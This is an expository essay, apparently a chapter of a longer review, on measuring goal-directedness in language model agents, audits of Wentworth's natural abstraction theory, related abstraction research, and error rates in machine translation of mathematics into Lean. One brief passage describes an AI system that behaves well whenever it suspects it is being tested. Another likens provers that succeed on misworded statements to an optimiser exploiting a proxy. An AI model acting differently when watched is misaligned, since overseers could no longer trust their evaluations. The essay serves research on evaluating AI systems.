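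Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment shows only that these classifiers could not extract the information from the weights. The weights did contain it, since anyone could presumably have identified a network's task by running it on a few examples.

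They recommend watching how agents behave together in realistic simulations, which requires no theory of what a goal is. This method would miss a system that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. They are still open to using the existing measures as practical tools in suitable settings, if researchers state the assumptions.

### A wrong goal or a wrong map

A system may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Comparing its behaviour with the best possible behaviour then understates how goal-directed it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to detect such mistakes by examining a model's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

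The model made optimal moves 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids, but only 79 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. It also fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But when there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. A score based only on the goal in the prompt would count these moves as mistakes without showing what the model was moving towards.

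To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was imprecise about walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal on the map the probe produced. The researchers infer that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

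Some of these matches may be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a map that puts the goal somewhere else. The decoded map explained the largest share of mistakes, 88 per cent, in grids with few walls, and the smallest, 37 per cent, in full mazes. The real maze also accounted for more of the model's moves overall than the decoded map did, about 87 per cent compared with 82.5. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to the probe's tendency to spread the positions of the model and the goal over several neighbouring squares. Allowing several candidate positions raised the decoded map's figure above the real maze's, but it also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

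Being able to read a map from the model's internal activity also doesn't prove that the model uses the map to make its choices. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of this activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect.

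## An outside audit of a research programme: the case of abstraction

Arghal and colleagues trained their probe to find walls, goals and other things that people already have words for. A network might organise the world in terms that nobody would recognise, and such a probe would then find very little. In his work on natural abstractions, John Wentworth tries to show that capable systems will mostly use concepts that people use too. In 2023 three alignment researchers, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, went through this work claim by claim, comparing the mathematics with Wentworth's English descriptions of it. They checked their understanding with him and showed him a draft.

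### The hope that different minds share their concepts

In this programme, an abstraction is a summary of part of the world that keeps only the information relevant to other parts. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The mouse can't predict what difference the exact position of each of the cat's hairs makes, because noise swamps such small effects before they reach the mouse. A dog chasing the cat has a different goal but would want the same summary. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for reasons like this, most minds end up with roughly the same summaries.

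Nate Soares, who had worked on a similar idea at MIRI, illustrates it with a box of gas. Suppose someone wants to predict the velocity of one particle a long time from now. With nearly perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power, she could simulate the whole box. Otherwise, her best forecast is a standard probability distribution that depends on the average energy. Being somewhat cleverer doesn't help, because there is no undiscovered "double-energy" that would improve the forecast. So even a superintelligence would have to use energy, or something equivalent to it.

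If trees, windows and human values were like energy in this respect, someone inspecting an AI could expect to find familiar concepts inside it, and developers could aim the AI at one of them. Wentworth also hopes a theory of abstraction will make it easier to find True Names for concepts such as "optimiser".

### Information at a distance and redundant information

Wentworth's first formal version treats an abstraction as the information about a thing that is still available far away. He named its main result the telephone theorem, after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two bits long, and each person passes on the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. After ten people, the first bit is intact, but the second carries less than 0.01 bits of information about its original value.

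The theorem covers any chain in which each link depends only on the one before. Information about the start can't increase along such a chain or fall below zero, so it levels off. Neighbouring links far enough along the chain therefore give almost the same probabilities for what the original message was. These probabilities are the "summary" in the theorem. Wentworth concluded that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

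His next version is based on information that appears in many places at once. For example, you can work out how fast a gear is turning from the average speed of the atoms in a small patch and their distance from the axle, but you can't work out the jitter of a single atom from a distant patch. To make this exact, Wentworth imagined repeatedly picking one of the variables that describe a system and replacing its value with a new one drawn at random, given the values of all the others. Any information about the original values that survives must have been present in more than one place. He later proposed another definition, the smallest variable that makes all the parts of the system independent of one another.

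Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, combine these ideas. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: the parts of the system are independent given the latent.
2. Redundancy: anyone can recover the latent from any one part alone.

Temperature is their standard example. We can work out the temperature of a whole gas from any sizeable chunk of it, and once we know the temperature, we learn practically nothing about one chunk from the detailed state of a distant one.

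Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and its bias p (the chance of heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. If we don't know the bias, each half is informative about the other, since after 350 heads in the first half we would expect about 350 in the second. If we do know the bias, the first half adds nothing to our predictions about the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because we can estimate the bias from either half with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500). This is about 0.022 if the coin is fair, so the two estimates will usually differ by only a few hundredths.

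Other summaries of the flips meet only one of the conditions. A complete list of the first 500 flips makes the halves independent, but nobody could recover it from the last 500. The side that came up more often is usually the same in both halves, but knowing which side it was doesn't make the halves independent, because 350 heads in one half would still lead us to expect far more than 260 in the other.

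There is also a difficulty with the word "roughly". Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in redundancy by how many bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after someone has seen one part. If the latent is the exact bias, which has infinitely many decimal places, this uncertainty is infinite. Rounding the bias makes it finite but weakens mediation. If we divide the range into tenths and use the tenth containing the bias as the latent, 500 flips leave about 0.4 bits of uncertainty, but the two halves still share about 0.6 bits of information about where in that tenth the bias lies. Using hundredths instead almost eliminates the mediation error but raises the redundancy error to about 2.8 bits.

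With more flips we could use finer divisions, but we would face the same trade-off. The errors do become smaller relative to all the information the halves share, which is about 3.4 bits for 1,000 flips and grows by half a bit each time the number of flips doubles.

### What the auditors proved and what they found missing

Chan wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem. Lang did the same for Wentworth's generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, but left some technical conditions unclear. That theorem concerns statistically sufficient summaries, which Shimi had claimed his four numbers were. Roughly, if a large, sparsely connected system has a sufficient summary much smaller than itself, most of its probability distribution has a convenient form called an exponential family, which includes the bell curve. Wentworth had hoped to apply this to redundant information and had mentioned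 a proof. He told the auditors that the proof was wrong and that he thought the claim itself was 80 per cent likely to be false. His results on redundant information remained sketches, and the auditors listed the steps that a proof would need.

The two main theorems were correct, but Wentworth had sometimes overstated what they showed. He had written that, by the telephone theorem, distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary", but the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If everyone in a game of telephone repeats a thousand-page book perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary is the whole book. The formal version of an abstraction therefore doesn't have to drop any detail, although an abstraction was supposed to drop most of it.

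The auditors also thought readers would misunderstand "perfectly conserved". Suppose the first listener mishears a bit one time in ten, the second one time in a hundred, the third one time in a thousand, and so on. The chance that the current version is right goes from 0.9 to 0.892 to 0.8912 and settles near 0.891. The theorem's summary changes slightly at every step, but about half a bit of information survives however long the line is. Wentworth explained in his original essay that the summaries become equal only in the limit, but a later overview left this out.

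Redundancy also fails to pick out individual concepts. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, so their product is too, and so is speed squared multiplied by temperature. Nobody thinks in terms of these mixtures. The auditors therefore separated the claim that all natural abstractions depend on redundant information from the claim that they form a roughly discrete set. They divided the programme into nine claims and found that the theorems gave little direct support to many of them. In particular, a theorem about redundancy doesn't show that minds use redundant information.

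### Wentworth's replies

The auditors objected that the theory measured information without considering how anyone would extract it. Their example was a scrambling function like the hash that caused trouble for mutual information. A mind that had only the scrambled version of a number would hardly share a concept with a mind that had the original. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had mainly been working on this for the past month.

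They also objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both about five metres to the left of a post or both about five metres to the right, with small independent errors that follow the same bell curve. If we describe them by their two positions, each position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. Physicists would accept a description by midpoint and distance apart just as readily. The midpoint reveals the side, but the distance reveals nothing about it, so the side is no longer redundant.

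Wentworth rejected this objection, arguing that physical influences are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, and that no sensible description would mix variables from five distant places. One of the auditors replied that describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems very sensible. Wentworth's answer is more convincing for an animal whose eyes and skin already divide the world into patches than for an AI that receives its data in some other form.

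The third objection was that the theorems concern infinite limits, while useful abstractions don't extend that far. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. This is a serious problem for the definition based on redrawing variables, as the coin example shows. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 flips were heads, and someone repeatedly picks a flip at random and redraws it using the bias estimated from the other 999. After half a million redraws, the expected surplus of heads over 500 has shrunk from 200 to about 74, and eventually no trace of the original count remains. By this definition, no finite number of flips contains redundant information about the bias. Wentworth agreed with this objection too, and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

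He basically agreed that there was a gap between the theorems and his claims for them. He said he had been a bit overexcited and had assumed, from experience in physics, that the summaries would be small.

The auditors' remaining complaints were about Wentworth's method. He had developed the theory so he could test the hypothesis by experiment, and three times in 2021 he seemed to expect experiments soon, but nearly two years after announcing the project he had not published a major experiment. He and a colleague had tried to compute abstractions in Conway's Game of Life, which basically didn't work. He had got better results with an image-generating network, but neither attempt had been written up. The auditors also wanted more precise statements and more connection with earlier research. Wentworth had left some of the mathematics for others to tidy up, and after about a year and a half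 nobody had done it.

Wentworth replied that he runs experiments when they help him find the right answer, and that he was still working out details where it is hard to know whether one is measuring the right thing. He also said he adds formality only when he believes it is the right formality. He thought academics have an incentive to fill the gaps in a proof with ad-hoc assumptions because this makes their work easier to defend. One auditor agreed and admitted having done this in past papers, but still thought more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster.

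This reply is consistent with Wentworth's essay on ad-hoc definitions, and Shimi's experience supports it. But the mistake about small summaries favours the auditors, because they didn't need the right definition of abstraction to notice it. Once they wrote down exactly what the theorem's summary was, anyone could see that nothing limited its size.

One of the auditors later wrote that the criticisms still stood but that the audit had perhaps not been very useful, partly because people were discussing natural abstractions much less by then. The same auditor regretted not making it clearer that the main disagreement was over Wentworth's progress, about which he had been far more optimistic than the auditors were.

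### Soares's review and the role of the observer

Soares published his own review soon afterwards. He had questioned Wentworth at length, including throughout a journey of about 36 hours. He focused on one theorem about redundant information and proposed a counterexample. Wentworth answered that the theorem applies only to variables that never repeat, so it needs infinitely many of them. Soares then found a case in which the finite results do not approach the infinite result as the number of variables grows, so the theorem could not serve even as an approximation. He asked how it could apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them.

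Soares had a different objection to the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The theorem assumes that a small sufficient summary exists, which he thought was close to assuming the conclusion, because he wanted to know why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap". He said he had been confusing the claim that distant parts share little information with the claim that there is a small summary of what each observation reveals about that information. The first might be true without the second.

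Soares found errors by reducing a grand claim to the smallest possible example. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a stranger offers a deal that costs Alice 1 dollar and gives Bob 3, and then one that costs Bob 1 dollar and gives Alice 3. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although accepting both would leave each 2 dollars better off. With only two people and two deals, the flaw in the argument is easy to see, because Alice and Bob could agree to accept both. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

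The two men disagreed about how misleading the published claims had been. A colleague of Wentworth's said he had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always told him that the mathematics was not yet robust. Soares replied that he had heard the same caveats and still thought Wentworth had oversold his results. Wentworth said that their conversations took place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was unusually high.

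Soares also doubted that the hypothesis would hold for everyday concepts. He expects any definition loose enough to include windows to include a vast number of other things. The ones a mind pays attention to would then depend on its design, training and goals. In a street of identical houses, for example, anyone can learn the thickness of the glass, the type of lock and the colour of the frame from any one house. This makes all three redundant, but a glazier, a burglar and a painter would each care about a different one. A theory that counts all three as natural would not predict which of them an AI will use.

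Readers of the audit raised related problems. One asked how the hypothesis accounts for the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three things, but nobody could discover this by examining the bottle, so "three" isn't redundant in the way a gear's speed is. Another pointed out that if the hypothesis is about "most" minds, a defender can dismiss any pair of minds that don't share a concept as an exception. The auditors also collected mixed experimental evidence. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar features, but Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda found that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, can learn different representations.

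### Judging an abstraction by its purpose

Jenner (2023), in *Research agenda*, instead proposed studying which abstractions of a computation (a program or neural network, for example) are useful for a particular purpose, such as detecting deception.

Jenner describes a computation as a set of memory states and a rule for getting from each state to the next. An abstraction keeps some of the information in the memory and discards the rest. The basic requirement is consistency. Running one step and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running a simplified step. Flint's digital abstraction layers had the same property. If a program repeatedly adds 3 to a number, keeping only the last digit is consistent, because the last digit is enough to work out the next one (a 9 is always followed by a 2). Keeping only the first digit is inconsistent, since 12 and 19 both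 start with 1 but the numbers that follow them, 15 and 22, start with different digits.

Jenner points out that two useless abstractions also pass this test perfectly. One keeps the entire memory, which simplifies nothing, and the other keeps nothing, so it can't predict anything. To exclude them, Jenner adds that an abstraction should be as small as possible and should help to predict specific aspects of the output that someone cares about. For the number program, the last digit is a good abstraction for someone who wants to know whether the result will be even, but useless for someone who wants to know when the number will pass a thousand.

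Proving that there is a unique smallest abstraction does not remove the need to specify a purpose. Jenner later proved that there is always a unique smallest consistent abstraction containing a given piece of information, but did not regard this as important progress. Because this abstraction must be perfectly consistent, it will often be the full computation. In the number program, for example, to predict the first digit at every future step, we need to know exactly when the number will pass 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on, and for that we need the number itself. The smallest consistent abstraction that includes the first digit therefore discards nothing, which makes it useless as an abstraction.

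For now, Jenner tests a definition by checking that it includes known examples of good abstractions and doesn't produce nonsensical ones. This only compares the definition with intuition, so finding out "what's actually helpful in practice" will take experiments. One proposal is for researchers to write a program, convert it into a neural network with a tool called Tracr, and see whether their method recovers the program's structure from the network. This test is attractive because they know the right answer in advance, though a network made this way may be much tidier than a trained one.

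Jenner is also less hopeful than Wentworth that a theory of abstraction will supply definitions of other concepts. He advises people whose main goal is to define "search" or "goal-directedness" to work on those concepts directly. This advice is similar to Wentworth's own advice to Shimi to start from a use-case.

The agenda was about two months old, and Jenner admitted that much of the difficulty was hidden in vague words like "useful". One commenter objected that nearly all real abstractions are leaky, so a theory of perfectly consistent ones probably leaves out 90 per cent of the work. Jenner agreed that real abstractions leak but expected most lessons from the consistent ones to apply to them too.

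### Guaranteed translation between two minds

Wentworth and Lorell answer some of the auditors' objections in their paper. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must fully account for the relation between the parts, so that the parts are independent given the latent. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

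For the "if" half, the two parts are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain any information they share. Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, so her latent is information the parts share. Bob's latent therefore determines hers.

For the "only if" half, suppose Bob's latent is a complete record of the first part. The parts are independent given that record, because nothing about the first part is left to learn. Alice's latent can be a function of the record only if she can recover her latent from the first part. Bob could also have used a record of the second part, so she must be able to recover her latent from the second part too.

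So any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, the kind of uniqueness Wentworth had long wanted for definitions. But the "only if" half depends on allowing Bob to use a complete recording as a concept, which a mind with limited memory would not do. Wentworth and Lorell say that, "absent further constraints", only natural latents give the guarantee, so weaker conditions might be enough for the minds we expect to meet.

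The results also hold approximately and for a finite number of observations, which addresses much of the complaint about infinite limits. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the first median is only 0.058 bits on average, and nearly all of it comes from coins close to fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

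Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose one part is a random bit and the other is a copy that is wrong one time in ten. Nothing about the bit can be recovered with certainty from each part alone, so only a constant is perfectly redundant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the parts independent. Wentworth and Lorell expect useful natural latents to be approximate. They give intuitive arguments that the temperature of a gas and the bias of a die are examples, but they don't show this for trees, windows or human values.

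The theorem deals with the objection about the choice of variables by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into two parts. The objection about extracting information still applies. Suppose one screen shows a long random number and another shows the same number scrambled by a function that is practically impossible to reverse. Both the number and its scrambled version are natural latents for the two screens. If Alice uses the number and Bob uses the scrambled version, the theorem guarantees that Bob's concept determines Alice's, but no computer could compute Alice's from Bob's in a reasonable time. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and say that the agents still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

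### Condensation

Uniqueness also doesn't determine how to divide information into separate concepts. If a gear's speed and temperature together form a natural latent, then the speed together with the product of speed and temperature is an equally good one, since each pair determines the other. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is an attempt to specify how information should be divided. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, reviews the theory and finds its goals and methods similar to Wentworth's.

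Ordinary compression packs information into as little space as possible. Demski explains in the follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, that this mixes everything together, while condensation sorts information into separate pieces, so that someone can answer a typical question by retrieving only a small part of it. He calls this property local relevance.

In an invented example, someone will ask about Anna, about Ben or about both. Describing either of them takes 20 bits, but 10 of those are the same for both because they live in the same house. With one book containing everything, a reader who asked only about Anna would have to read all 30 bits. With a separate book for each person, that reader would read only 20, but one who asked about both would read 40. With three books, one for the house and one each for what is specific to Anna and to Ben, a reader reads 20 bits for one person and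 30 for both, which is the least possible in each case. The book about the house is also a natural latent for the two descriptions, because anyone can recover it from either description, and the descriptions are independent given its contents.

*A summary of condensation* raises the worry behind all this work, which is that the way a mind divides its model of the world into concepts often seems arbitrary and may depend on the mind's assumptions and details of how it was built. The three books show that some divisions are better than others for a given set of questions. But the best division still depends on what people want to know, because if they also began to ask about the roof of the house alone, it would be better to give the roof its own book.

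## Error rates when machines translate statements into formal language

The auditors of Wentworth's work compared his mathematics with his English by hand, one claim at a time. Researchers who check mathematics by computer face a similar task on a much larger scale and have begun to count the mistakes. They write statements in a formal language such as Lean so that a program can check every step of a proof. In autoformalisation, a machine, usually a language model, translates ordinary mathematical text into such a language.

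### What the checker certifies

Lean compiles a statement if its symbols are defined and fit together grammatically. A small core program called the kernel checks that any proof supplied establishes the statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel guarantees nothing else. If a translator leaves out a condition, a valid proof may establish the wrong theorem.

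Some of Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula that looks right. Lean gives every expression a value, so 2/0 is 0, and in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. The formula a − b + b = a is then false when a is 2 and b is 3 in the natural numbers, since the left side equals 3.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a subtler case in a collection of combinatorics problems. N was meant to be the smallest period of a pattern, so the translation required that no smaller number be a period. But the definition used made 0 a period of every pattern, so nothing could meet the requirement. The theorem was therefore vacuously true, like the sentence about the shutdown button when nobody presses it.

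### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. The best system, GPT-5.2 working as an agent with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled. The judges rejected 67 of these. Three human reviewers examined those 67, and a majority found real errors in 54. So at least 27 per cent of the translations that compiled did not state the textbook's theorem. The true figure is probably a little higher, since an expert who checked 70 of the accepted translations found 3 wrong.

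One of the errors concerned a set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. According to the textbook, such a set contains the identity matrix, with the unstated assumption that every matrix in the set is invertible. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity.

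Whether a translation compiles is easy to measure, but it is a poor sign of whether the translation is good, and it becomes a worse one when a system works towards it. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled but were rejected from 9 to 76. In runs with feedback, the judges accepted 83 per cent of translations that took one or two steps and only 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 or more. Harder statements presumably need more steps, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference.

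Newer models did much better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt at each statement, without tools, and about 95 per cent of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately reviewed the rejections and attributed only 4 of the 54 to translation errors. Most of the rest were the judge's mistakes.

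The judge became less useful because bad translations became rarer. Suppose it wrongly rejects a tenth of good translations and wrongly accepts a tenth of bad ones. If 300 translations in a thousand are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are right. If only 10 in a thousand are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so only 8 per cent are right.

The figure of 4 errors has weaknesses. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 was partly assessing its own output, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data. On a sample that people had already labelled, the same review procedure missed about one error in six. Even so, the fall from 54 errors to a handful is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

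People also make mistakes when translating statements into formal language. Min, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that later researchers corrected 118 of the 371 human translations (31.8 per cent) in ProofNet, a widely used collection. In PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems, the figure is at least 58 of 672 (8.6 per cent).

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of more than 7,500 statements, many of them from current research, that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. People and language models audited 100 of these and found at least 14 that did not match their originals. Seven had changed slightly but were still reasonable problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

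The highest error rate comes from a study that didn't use Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of its answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the problem Erdős meant. In most of the other 50, the system read a technical term in a valid but unintended sense because nobody had told it the website's conventions. In others, the problem was misstated, either on the website or by Erdős himself.

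The four-fifths rate applies only to the problems the machine solved. The 50 misread problems are about 7 per cent of all 700. Misreadings are far more common among the solved problems because a misread problem is often easier than the real one. Anyone who runs a prover on a list of statements and looks only at its successes will therefore see the higher rate. Although the prover isn't designed to favour misworded statements, its search concentrates on them, much as an optimiser finds the gap between a proxy and its target.

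### Erdős problem 124

The website belongs to the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by the company Harmonic, on problem 124, and it produced a proof in Lean.

The problem starts with some whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. Subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals of the results must give at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

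Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives two versions in Lean and in English. In the one Aristotle solved, the powers of each base d start at d⁰, which is 1. The harder version allows only dᵏ and higher powers, where k is a number of at least 1 chosen in advance. It also requires that no whole number above 1 divide all the bases. Without that condition it would fail trivially, since if every base were even, every sum would be even too.

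Allowing the 1s makes the problem easy. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the available pieces in order of size are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, with one 1 from each base. The proof has three steps:

1. Let P be the next piece in the list. For each base d, the powers of d that come before P add up to at least (P − 1)/(d − 1), by the usual formula for such sums.
2. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least P − 1, because the reciprocals add up to at least 1. So no piece is more than 1 larger than the sum of all the pieces before it.
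3. If the earlier pieces can make every total up to S, and the next piece P is at most S + 1, then together they can make every total up to S + P. Continuing in this way produces every whole number. This last step is a known result called Brown's criterion.

With k equal to 1, the pieces are 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The argument fails at the first piece, because 3 exceeds the sum of the smaller pieces, which is 0, by more than 1. No combination of pieces adds up to 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, and the hard question is whether such gaps eventually stop.

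In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users opened by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that somebody who knew the problem should confirm the statement before anyone got excited. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. Erdős asked the easier one, without coauthors, in two obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the harder problem there, but called this pure speculation. He added that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

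Other sources are more definite. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis". Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalisation, which can suggest that the error came from the translation into Lean. However, the gap between the easy problem and the hard one was already in the English, so a perfect translation of the 1997 wording would have given the same easy theorem. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement did at first contain a separate translation error, an extra condition that nobody had intended, but Aristotle's proof never used it.

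### Four ways to check a translation

One check is to have a program translate the Lean statement back into English, then compare the two English versions. Min and colleagues note that this comes with no guarantee, because language models do both the translating and the comparing. The check could easily miss the matrix error. A natural back-translation would be "closed under products and inverses", which is almost exactly what the textbook says and would again hide the odd meaning of "inverse" in Mathlib. Problem 124 would also pass, since the English would match the wording on the website.

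Another way to check a translation is to prove that it is equivalent to a version people already trust. The difficulty is deciding which proof steps to allow. Any two theorems follow from each other given the rest of mathematics, so a test that allowed any proof would accept 1 + 1 = 2 as a correct translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Min and colleagues describe a checker, BEq+, that allows only simple automatic steps. Of the pairs it marks as equivalent, 98 per cent are, but it finds only 48 per cent of all equivalent pairs. It can still wrongly accept a pair when both statements are easy to prove, such as n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n.

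Another of their examples shows that no setting would satisfy everyone. Suppose the original statement is that a certain complicated integral is greater than 0, and the translation is that 1/4 is greater than 0. Most people would reject this translation, although the integral does equal 1/4. The method also needs a trusted version to compare with. A new statement may not have one, and an existing one may contain errors, as ProofNet's did.

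A third check is to test what follows from the statement. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are supporting statements of this kind. Some are trivial facts that a new definition should imply, and others develop the definition for later use. The maintainers also regularly run automated provers on the collection. If a prover quickly proves or disproves a supposedly open conjecture, the formal statement is usually faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built programs that search for counterexamples and contradictory conditions. They ran them on about 10,000 statements from five collections and obtained 398 machine-checked proofs of defects. These figures don't give an error rate, because many statements appear in several versions of the same collection.

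Tests like these expose statements that are false, empty or far too easy. They are much less likely to catch a statement that differs from the original but is just as hard, like half of the 14 that the audit found. They also depend on which cases someone thinks to test. The DeepMind page on problem 124 lists the bases 3, 4 and 7 as a case with a known positive answer. The easier version passes that test, so the test doesn't reveal the missing condition.

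The remaining check is expert review. In the procedure *MathAdv* (2026) describes, a language model and a human expert both compare the translation with the original, and another expert makes a final check. Experts can notice that a problem is not what its author had in mind, which no program reading only the text can reliably do. But experts disagree with each other. The three reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* gave the matrix translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On the rejected translations that people had labelled, any two reviewers agreed about faithfulness only 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The majority also passed two translations that Lean later showed to be wrong, one of which had dropped the condition a ≤ b.

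### Checking the machine proofs of 2026

Several large results announced in 2026 used formal statements that other people had written earlier. *Formal Conjectures* reports that formal proofs of its existing statements confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, in algebra, and a solution to the Hopf problem, in geometry. OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Its Lean statement is the one from *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to notation and other technical details. The result covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem.

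Using an existing formal statement prevents anyone from adjusting the theorem to fit the proof. It also means outsiders have had time to read the statement before anyone had a stake in it. The statement can still be wrong, as the audit of 100 shows, and this approach works only for problems famous enough that someone has already formalised them.

For less famous problems, the checking may be less independent. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, mainly used AI agents both to write the Lean statements and to review them. The review did catch a subtle fault in a version of Vaught's conjecture, which concerns how many countable models a logical theory can have. This version said that the number is either countable or equal to the number of real numbers. That follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which says that there is no size in between and which the usual axioms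 of mathematics neither prove nor refute. The collection therefore omits the problem.

Some authors tell readers the limits of their formal theorem. A package on Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, contains a disproof of one form of Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Its description lists the axioms that the proof uses and states that the theorem is weaker than OpenAI's result on the same conjecture.

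### Why the rates do not carry over to concepts such as knowledge

None of these studies translated a concept from alignment research, and their error rates depend on mathematics having settled definitions. A reviewer checking a translation of "group" can look up a definition that every textbook shares and Mathlib already contains. Min and colleagues say that translating single statements looks manageable largely because people have already built libraries like Mathlib, and that where definitions are missing, the main work is constructing them. "Knowledge" has no standard definition to look up, and Flint's four attempts to define it show how hard it would be to write one.

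A machine could translate Flint's second definition, the one based on mutual information, into Lean without error, and the definition would still wrongly count the orbiting rock as learning about human affairs. The Lean would compile and would read correctly when translated back into English, and a checker could prove it equivalent to any other correct formula for mutual information. An expert asked only whether the Lean matched the original sentence would approve it.

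*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalisations by where they arise. The translator may misrepresent a clear statement, the statement may be incomplete, or it may differ from what its author meant. At least 83 per cent of the 291 faults that contributors have fixed in the collection were translation errors. Better models should keep reducing these, but better translation can't correct an original statement that nobody has realised is wrong.

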